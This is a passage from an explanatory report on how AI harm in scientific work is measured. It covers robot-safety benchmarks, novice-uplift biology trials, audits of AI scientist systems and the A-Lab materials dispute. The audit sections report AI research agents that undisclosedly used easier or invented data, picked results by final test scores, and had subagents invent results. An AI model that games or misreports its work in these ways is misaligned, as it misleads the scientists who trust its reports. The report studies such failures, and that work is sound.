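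Finally, a model that gives a safe answer in a chat may still act unsafely. *SayDo* (2026) is meant to measure this failure, which text-based safety tests miss. It tests six general-purpose models as they control simulated robots in eleven tasks with hazards such as mixing bleach with acid or lighting a fire near fabric. In closed-loop control, a model chooses an action, receives new information about the scene and chooses again. The benchmark also includes an operator who insists on continuing. These tests are closer to laboratory work than a chat is, but they don't show how a model would act with real robots and hazards.

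### Tasks that take days

Benchmark tasks usually end within minutes or hours, while a research project can last for months. A model that gets each step of a procedure right 98 percent of the time would score 98 percent on a test of single steps, but if its errors are independent, it would complete a 20-step procedure without error only about two-thirds of the time. The success rate in practice may be higher, because a person or the model may correct an early mistake, or lower, because one wrong assumption can spoil every later step.

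Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2025), in *From Task Executors to Research Partners*, looked for benchmarks that measure such long work in preclinical biomedical research, meaning all research before trials in patients. They screened 1,803 records from three databases and two preprint servers, covering January 2018 to October 2025, and found 14 benchmarks that met their criteria. All 14 test separate components, such as the quality of a data analysis, the validity of a hypothesis or the design of a protocol.

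The review gives the example of a researcher who explores heart data on Monday, refines a hypothesis on Tuesday, changes the protocol on Thursday after a budget discussion, and writes a proposal the following week. A component benchmark could test the analysis, the hypothesis and the protocol, but none of the 14 benchmarks would check whether the assistant still used Tuesday's hypothesis when it designed Thursday's experiment, or whether the proposal reflected the budget limit. An assistant could pass every component test and still propose an experiment that the laboratory had already ruled out.

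Weidener and colleagues propose evaluating dialogue quality, workflow coordination, continuity between sessions and the researcher's experience. They work at Bio Protocol, which is building its own research agents, so they have an interest in how such systems are judged. Their finding about components is plausible but not very surprising, since seven of the 14 benchmarks mainly test knowledge or the understanding of scientific text, and some of those date from before chat assistants became common. The review shows that these benchmarks could not detect failures in long projects, but it gives no evidence that systems with high component scores actually fail in them.

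### Why people miss errors

The oven fire and the centrifuge examples concern the quality of the output and how it fits the setting. Automation bias affects the catch rate. Zhou and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding" that may lead researchers to overestimate a model's reliability. Mistakes are hard to spot in fluent, confident text, and after a long run of correct answers, checking feels like a waste of time.

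Where the errors fall also matters. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, all of them in unit conversions, which make up a tenth of the outputs. Scientists soon learn this and catch every error by carefully checking those 1,000 outputs. A better model makes only 200 errors, but they are scattered at random. Checking 1,000 outputs just as carefully now catches only about 20 errors and leaves about 180, because the scientists no longer know where to look.

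Some experimental evidence supports this. Kulveit and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and others, which found that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people find it hard to predict how a complex model will behave. That work was not done in laboratories, so it shows that the effect is possible, but the size of the effect in science is unknown.

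However, in one study that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people working with AI to assess systematic reviews were accurate 89 to 96 percent of the time and did better than either people or AI alone. A person assessing a published review has the source at hand and can compare it with the AI's output line by line. People may well catch errors at a high rate in that sort of work and at a low rate in an overnight run on a robot.

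The catch rate may also change over time. Another study they cite found that trust in AI teammates tends to decline because people overestimate them at first. If scientists do the same, the catch rate might be lower in the first week than in the sixth month. But if nothing goes visibly wrong during those months, they could just as easily start checking less carefully. A benchmark run on the model alone can't show which will happen, so investigators have to measure the catch rate with people, for example by planting known errors.

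### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

The clearest evidence that early scores can mislead comes from a study of research ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) built on an earlier study in which experts rated research ideas about language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work.

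In the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea, chosen at random from the topics they preferred. They weren't told whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months to carry out the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details, such as the dataset, but could not change the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

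Before the work, the AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.38 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.60. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.41 and the human ideas 3.97. For expected or actual effectiveness, the AI ideas' score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures used in both rounds.

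The study firmly establishes that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better in the end. When Si and colleagues treated each project as one data point, the final differences were too small to rule out chance with only 43 projects. The differences in most scores became significant when they treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, but several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

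Reviewers had assumed that the proposed methods would work, because they had no results to judge. One AI idea called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer saw as a potential major contribution. This was too expensive, so the researcher used an automatic judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the method helped. Researchers made the same change to six of the 24 AI ideas and to none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the main result. Most of the fall in scores seems to come from weaknesses that only the experiments revealed, such as poor performance, high cost or a missing comparison with established methods.

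These reviewers were experts who read the ideas carefully. If they could not see the weaknesses in advance, a laboratory that relies on a model for its hypotheses probably can't either. The likely harm is wasted work. The researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours each, and a group that chose projects by their early scores would have spent those hours on ideas that turned out no better than the ones it rejected.

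An ordinary laboratory would probably waste less. Si and colleagues had to forbid changes to the core method in order to test the original ideas, but a researcher who sees a method failing after two weeks would normally change it or stop. The study also covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the AI that wrote the ideas dates from 2024. Ideas could take longer to fail and waste more in a field with slower experiments, such as cell biology, but this is a guess until someone repeats the study in such a field.

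### What benchmarks remain good for

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that a laboratory can cheaply test a new model on several hundred questions overnight, before any scientist relies on it, and repeat the test on next month's version. This is why even Kulveit and colleagues would screen every model this way first.

Benchmarks are also useful for studying dangers that are too rare or too serious to wait for. In the earlier example, the better model produces 8 harms in 10,000 uses. An observer who watched 500 uses would expect 10 errors, 4 of them uncaught, and 0.4 harms. The observer would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no harm, and the laboratory might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. No investigator would let a real robot mix bleach and acid as a test, but a simulation can run that test as often as necessary.

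A benchmark changes only the model, so it can also show which part of a task causes trouble. In a field study, a new model might arrive in the same month as a new technician, and it would be hard to tell which made the difference. In *LABSHIELD*, the models that best identified unsafe factors were also the most accurate on high-risk tasks, and attention maps showed that models neglected transparent containers. A field investigator can therefore watch the steps that involve clear glassware and see whether anyone notices when the model misses something.

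Published tests lose some of their value once developers can train for them. *SayDo* acknowledges in its Impact Statement that a developer could optimise for the benchmark without improving the underlying behaviour, and the team is building a set of tasks that it will hold back. *SayDo* also reports whether a model chooses safe alternatives, because a robot that refuses every instruction would never act unsafely but would be useless in a laboratory.

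A benchmark could also be wrong about the amount of harm and still rank models correctly. If the model with the higher score did less harm in every laboratory, a manager could use the score to choose between models without knowing the catch rate. The invented institute shows how the ranking could be wrong, but not how often it is. To find out, investigators would have to follow several models in comparable laboratories and count the errors, catches and harms for each.

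## What happened when novices used AI in real laboratories?

Two groups of researchers have had people with little or no experience do laboratory work, given half of them an AI system, and recorded how far they got. Both groups were concerned about biological weapons and set out to measure uplift rather than harm in scientific practice. But their results are also useful for studying harm, because the participants worked with real equipment and living cells for days or weeks.

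### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger study, a randomised controlled trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. AI systems had already outscored specialists on written virology questions, but one of the trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that nobody knew whether novices could use this ability to do bench work they could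 not otherwise do.

Participants were given five tasks. The first was pipetting, or measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three were keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. These three core tasks model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff provided safety training but no protocols or technical advice, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so members of the public might have got less help from the same models.

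The team pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its main outcome and planned analysis before participants started. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors saw only code numbers. The participants knew whether they had AI. The team changed some pass marks, and lowered the one for virus production after the study had ended, but it did so before learning which samples came from which group. Blinding was especially useful because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which might well prefer a finding of no effect. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

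The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
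| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

(The counts for the single tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

Cell culture shows the clearest difference, with success rates of 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, and the corresponding probability was 2.5 percent. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. These probabilities come from one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from AI. Tests that also checked for harm would roughly double them. The team also tested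 several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The cell-culture result is therefore suggestive, and I would not base a policy on it alone.

The virus-production result is harder to interpret because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt this step. In the AI group, 14 of the 53 people who passed went on to produce the virus (26 percent), compared with 9 of 42 in the internet group (21 percent). Part of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from its lead in cell culture.

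### How a null result can hide a modest benefit

So few people finished the core tasks that chance could easily have decided which group had more finishers. If 6.6 percent of novices finish without AI, and AI makes them 1.4 times as likely to finish, a trial of this size would average about five finishers in the internet group and seven in the AI group. The AI group would still have fewer finishers in about one trial in five. The observed result, four finishers in the AI group and five in the internet group, is therefore compatible with AI helping novices, making no difference, or making them less likely to finish.

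Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability, and used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. The team estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and about an 85 percent probability that it is above 1. The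 team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the pre-registered one.

The other sign of a benefit is that people in the AI group tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, gives the count as 16 of 17.) The team estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

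The 21 out of 22 result is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at every later step. Three of the tasks also included a step that people could pass by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In molecular cloning, the AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. AI seems to have helped people begin, which could matter a great deal over a longer period, but starting sooner with the wrong materials achieves little.

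### What the participants came to think of the models

In weeks 2 and 8, the team asked the AI group how much AI was helping them and the internet group how much it would have helped. Belief in AI's usefulness fell in the AI group and rose in the internet group. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

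The people without AI had no chance to see it fail, which may explain why their faith in it grew. If the same thing happens in working laboratories, a ban on AI tools could lead staff to overestimate them, and perhaps make staff more inclined to use them without permission. The trial did not test this.

The AI group had good reason for its doubts. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report finding frequent incorrect advice in the participants' transcripts. Their analysis suggests that bad advice, as well as missing tacit knowledge, held the novices back, since even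 a participant with perfect technique would have failed by following a wrong recommendation.

People who used the models more did not clearly do better. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users had somewhat higher odds of success in cell culture, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The amount of use was also not randomly assigned. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so heavy use could result from difficulty even if it also improves the odds of success.

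### What the trial rules out

A finding of "no significant difference" does not by itself show that an effect is small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring harmful uplift, which is an increase in a person's ability to cause harm. To avoid this problem, it recommends that investigators decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then test whether the data exclude it. It defines the effect as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and gives a ratio of 5 as an example of a worrying effect.

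By that standard the trial is reassuring. The upper limit on the ratio is about 2.6 for both the main outcome and the pooled estimate, so a fivefold increase looks very unlikely for novices like these, using mid-2025 models on tasks like these. But a ratio of 2.6 would still raise the share of novices who complete the core tasks from 6.6 to about 17 percent. No trial can determine whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how many people might try and what they could do with the result.

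The ratio of success rates with and without AI is hard to interpret when success without AI is either common or absent. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, but in a small study it could easily be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5 percent, a control group of ten people will have no successes about 60 percent of the time. Investigators should report the number of successes next to the ratio, so that readers can tell a new ability from a chance result.

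Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person adds anything. This would require a robot at a lab bench but is easy to arrange on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and programming tasks related to biosecurity, with similar models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

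Comparing 4.16 with 1.4 supports only the claim that large gains on a computer need not carry over to laboratory work. It does not show that two-thirds of the benefit disappears at the bench, because the participants, tasks and outcomes all differed, and answering a question accurately is different from producing a living cell culture. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also treats the two studies as complementary.

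The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to link the tasks into one continuous project. They could not ask another person for help, as a novice outside the trial might. The trial also did not measure how AI affects trained scientists.

The trial is also limited evidence about current models. As of early November 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which novices used 2026 models in a physical laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models did, but no participant acted on the new advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, but it doesn't involve anyone doing laboratory work either. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem in 2025, repeating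 the trial with current models might well show a bigger effect.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The smaller study took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. A separate test would then check whether the bacteria had made it.

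On the first day, four of the five people in the internet group and all five in the AI group passed. The second day was the hardest, with one of the remaining four in the internet group passing, compared with three of five in the AI group. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. In total, one person passed all three days without AI and three did with it. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce this difference about one time in four.

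Participants who failed could try again. After two attempts, three people in the internet group and four in the AI group had passed every day's visible checks. But the confirming test found the protein in samples from only two of the three in the internet group and three of the four in the AI group.

Help from experts also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When participants got stuck, a specialist could step in, for instance by helping them write another prompt, and those who reached an impasse received brief guidance before their second attempt. This let the investigators watch more people attempt the later stages, which was sensible in a pilot. But helping people in the internet group can hide a benefit of AI, while improving participants' prompts can make AI look more useful than it would be for novices working alone.

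The pilot's best-known observation was made during preparation, when volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model used in the reported study seemed not to have this problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A missing button is confusing, but the person can see that something is wrong. An instruction to turn a real dial to the wrong setting would be more dangerous, because nothing on the machine would show the error.

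### Choosing a task, and the case for description

According to the pilot, a good task should meet five criteria, listed here in order of importance. It should be *safe*, so that no likely mistake creates a hazard. It should be *resolving*, so that very few people can complete it without AI and there is room for improvement. It should be *representative* of what the people of concern would actually do, with the equipment they would have. It should be *segmented*, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. And it should be *objective*, with outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

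The Active Site trial shows a difficulty with the second criterion. Its core tasks were resolving by this definition, because only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed them. But hardly anyone in the AI group completed them either, so the investigators learned very little from the main comparison. A task needs to be hard without AI and reasonably achievable with it, and nobody can know whether it is until they try it on people. Cell culture was far too easy by the pilot's criterion, since more than half of the internet group managed it, yet it produced the most informative result in the trial.

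Participants in the trial could work on several tasks in parallel, but those who failed cell culture could not attempt virus production. If staff had segmented the tasks by giving these participants healthy cells, all 153 could have attempted virus production, and the comparison would have included the whole randomised sample.

The pilot's researchers would rather record in detail what participants do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, than aim for statistical power. One reason is that samples are usually small. They also argue that people differ too much and that outcomes are too hard to measure.

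The larger trial supports half of this argument. Its single yes-or-no outcome, whether participants finished, was its least informative measure. The steps, the requests for materials and the transcripts explained much more. Rodriguez and colleagues could examine the models' advice more than a year later only because the trial had kept detailed records.

But description without numbers can mislead. In the pilot, three times as many people succeeded on the first attempt with AI as without it. An observer who had watched those ten people closely would probably have concluded that the effect was large, and could have given a convincing explanation for it. The trial had 15 times as many participants, and its results make a threefold effect look unlikely, at least for the tasks and models it tested. Observation is good for finding problems such as the red button, but researchers have to count them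 to learn how often they happen.

As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests a group of about 100 people if a determined person has a 1 percent chance of giving up on the AI after a failure. The aim is to catch successes that occur about 1 percent of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 people.

### From uplift to harm

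Both studies measured what people achieved, but neither reports outcomes for accidents or waste. Someone can achieve a great deal and still get hurt, waste expensive material or believe a false result. Researchers could add measures of accidents and waste to a similar trial at fairly modest cost.

Accidents would be the hardest to measure, because investigators rightly choose harmless materials and train everyone in safety. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common. Participants in the Active Site trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, split almost equally between the groups. If the internet group had one near miss per 1,000 hours, observers would record about 11. If the rate were twice as high in the AI group, they would record about 23 there, and a trial of this size would detect that difference only about half the time. Observers would also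 need a clear definition of a near miss, and would ideally judge from video that does not reveal each participant's group.

Wasted material is easier to measure, because a laboratory can log what people request and throw away. To use invented numbers, if AI made success 1.4 times as likely but participants used twice as much material, each success would take about 43 percent more material. AI could also reduce waste. In cell culture, participants who succeeded needed a median of three attempts with AI, compared with four in the internet group. In molecular cloning, the early requests for wrong materials suggest that AI could increase waste, though Hong and colleagues do not report how much material anyone wasted.

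An investigator could measure false confidence by asking participants how likely their sample is to pass before they hand it in. If 20 people each say 80 percent and only ten samples pass, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. The investigator could then test whether AI widens that gap. Zhang and colleagues already asked their participants to record their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals. The question in the Active Site trial was about the usefulness of the models, which is different because a person can lose faith in a chatbot in general and still trust the answer they have just followed.

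The most valuable addition would be a count of results that people wrongly believe to have worked. In the Los Alamos pilot, seven people passed every visible check, but two of their samples failed the confirming test. Seven people are far too few to compare the groups, but the two failures are examples of what to count. In an ordinary laboratory without that final test, both people might have based their next experiment on a protein that was not there. The Active Site trial had more chances to observe this, since participants submitted samples for blind assessment throughout. However, a failed submission does not prove that the participant believed the sample was good, because people with unlimited attempts may submit one just to see what happens. Asking participants how confident they were before each assessment would distinguish those who wrongly believed they had succeeded from those who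 were unsure.

Both studies also kept participants from getting ordinary help from colleagues, so that any difference would come from the AI. That was right for measuring uplift, but colleagues are one of the main ways mistakes are caught in a laboratory. A student about to follow bad advice may stop when someone at the next bench asks what they are doing. AI could make that conversation less likely if the student asks the chatbot instead, and investigators can observe this effect only where participants are able to ask colleagues.

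## How would a study find errors that reach the research record?

An error can mislead many more people once it enters the research record (the papers and datasets that other scientists build on). By then it is also harder to find, because a paper describes the final analysis and leaves out most of what its authors tried. To find such errors, an investigator needs to compare the published account with what happened. This comparison is easier with AI scientist systems, because they can keep a much fuller log than most human researchers do.

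### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults in machine-learning research. They invented a task so that it would not be in the underlying models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from labelled examples.

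The first fault is testing a method only on easy datasets. Each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, which gave each dataset a random code for a name and showed the best score so far on it. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had those scores, and 18 percent when they were withheld. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, although the order changed every time.

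Data leakage means that information from the final test gets into the development of the method. To detect it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so that even a perfect method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above that limit in five of its 20 runs, three times with a score of 100 percent. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and the papers it wrote did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time.

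The third fault is reporting whichever measure looks best. The systems could report either of two equally valid accuracy scores, and the wrong labels made one look worse. Neither system consistently favoured the better-looking score. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions mentioned first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs.

The last fault, post-hoc selection, means trying many versions and reporting the one that scores best on the final test. If ten methods are all really 70 percent accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 72 percent on a test of 1,000 items by luck alone. Researchers are supposed to choose a version using other data and run the final test once. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate projects, then reversed the test scores so that the best project on the other data had the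 worst test score and the worst had the best. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best project on the other data 82 percent of the time and never picked the worst. Afterwards, it picked the best 31.5 percent of the time and the worst 49 percent. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less sharply. This is probably the most serious of the four results, because readers never learn about the discarded versions.

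### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit projects from the two systems. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the paper, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the log traces and the code.

For a study of harm, these figures are more useful when split into faults found and false alarms. With only the paper, the auditor found 47 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 44 percent of the sound projects. With everything, it found 78 percent and wrongly flagged 30 percent. If one project in ten had a fault, an audit of 1,000 projects at those last rates would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. A journal could use such an audit to decide which papers to examine, but rejecting papers on that basis would be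 unfair.

A human auditor might do better or worse. Some faults were rare in the real projects, so the team inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. These inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Still, the difference between the two conditions is large, and it makes sense that discarded results are easier to find in a record that contains them. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with AI-generated papers. An investigator studying a laboratory should arrange to keep both from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

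### Errors that someone notices and nobody fixes

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used newer agents and better-informed judges. They took a research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference. These researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise weaknesses that a hurried reviewer might miss.

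Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that went beyond the evidence. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. An auditor who reran its code could get the same numbers and still miss this error, because it is in the reasoning.

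In the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (a helper program that the main agent had started) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true catch rate were only 55 percent, the main agent would catch all five about one time in 20.

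The agents handled criticism less well. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over some fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. Investigators should record whether anyone fixed an error as well as whether anyone noticed it, because a weakness listed ninth among fourteen comments may reach the published paper unchanged.

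The study covered two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain them. The agents also had to produce a paper. A scientist with the same disappointing results could have dropped the project, and then no error would have reached the record.

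### Checking published results with and without AI

Most scientists work with an AI assistant and are expected to notice its mistakes themselves. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large experiment to this situation, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science study, with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers had chosen studies with errors they already knew about but had not made public.

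Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, the data or the code themselves.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
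| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the organisers had measured only whether teams reproduced the results, they would have concluded that AI assistance did no harm.

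It isn't clear why this happened. The AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation of over-reliance, although that difference could be due to chance. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so we can't infer much about today's agents from the poor results of the AI-led teams. The experiment suggests that having an assistant can make people worse at finding mistakes in general, but it doesn't measure how often people catch an assistant's own mistakes, because the errors were in other people's published code.

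### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over errors from an automated physical laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software checks whether the synthesis worked by comparing the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target material. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

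Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, found faults in the analysis of 35, and concluded that none of the materials was new. In 18 cases, the predicted pattern fitted the measurements too badly to prove anything. In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the standard database.

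The most common fault, in 24 cases, concerned the arrangement of the atoms. Two metals in a crystal can take fixed positions (ordered) or share the same positions at random (disordered). The A-Lab's targets were often ordered versions of known disordered materials, and Leeman and colleagues found no evidence that the products were ordered. Five of the products were probably known relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

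This looks like an emergent harm. The targets came from a list of predicted materials that contained no disordered compounds, and the software looked for the listed structure in the X-ray patterns. According to Leeman and colleagues, the team did not consider whether it had made the known disordered version instead. A solid-state chemist working by hand might well have considered that possibility, although human chemists misread X-ray patterns too.

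Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that a person could do a better analysis of the X-ray data, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported. Szymanski and colleagues later explained in an *Author Correction* (2026) that they had meant "new to the prediction platform" and not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

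So the same experiments yield either 35 faulty analyses out of 36 or four doubtful ones out of 40. The critics asked whether the evidence supported the claim of a new material, while the correction addressed whether the A-Lab had made what it was trying to make. Neither group was ideally placed to judge, because the critics had to recover the measurements from published graphs and the A-Lab's team was checking its own work, although other experts reviewed the re-analysis. An investigator should write down the exact claim being made for each result before anyone looks for errors, and have people with no stake in the result settle disagreements.

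### What to count

A field study can use real work to estimate material errors per output and the catch rate, which are both terms in the formula for expected harms. Investigators first need to decide what counts as one output. A single answer, a script and a finished table are all reasonable choices, but the definition has to stay the same throughout the study.

They should also record the stage at which someone catches each error. The table below uses invented numbers for a laboratory whose AI tools make 100 material errors in a year.

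| Who could catch the error | Errors still present | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist who asked for the output | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Colleagues at a laboratory meeting | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| Peer reviewers | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Readers, within two years | 20 | 2 | 10% |

If the laboratory plans its next experiments straight after the meeting, its catch rate is 75 percent. Reviewers and readers find another seven errors, but only after the laboratory has acted on them. The record contains 18 errors that nobody has found.

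AI could weaken the second stage in particular. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach and colleagues (2026) asked teams to produce a research paper with several AI tools. The teams' reflections and logs suggested that AI produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and that members' private AI sessions made it harder to keep a shared understanding of the work. Because the project was a pilot, this is closer to a hypothesis than a conclusion. An investigator could test it by counting how many colleagues look at each output before the group relies on it.

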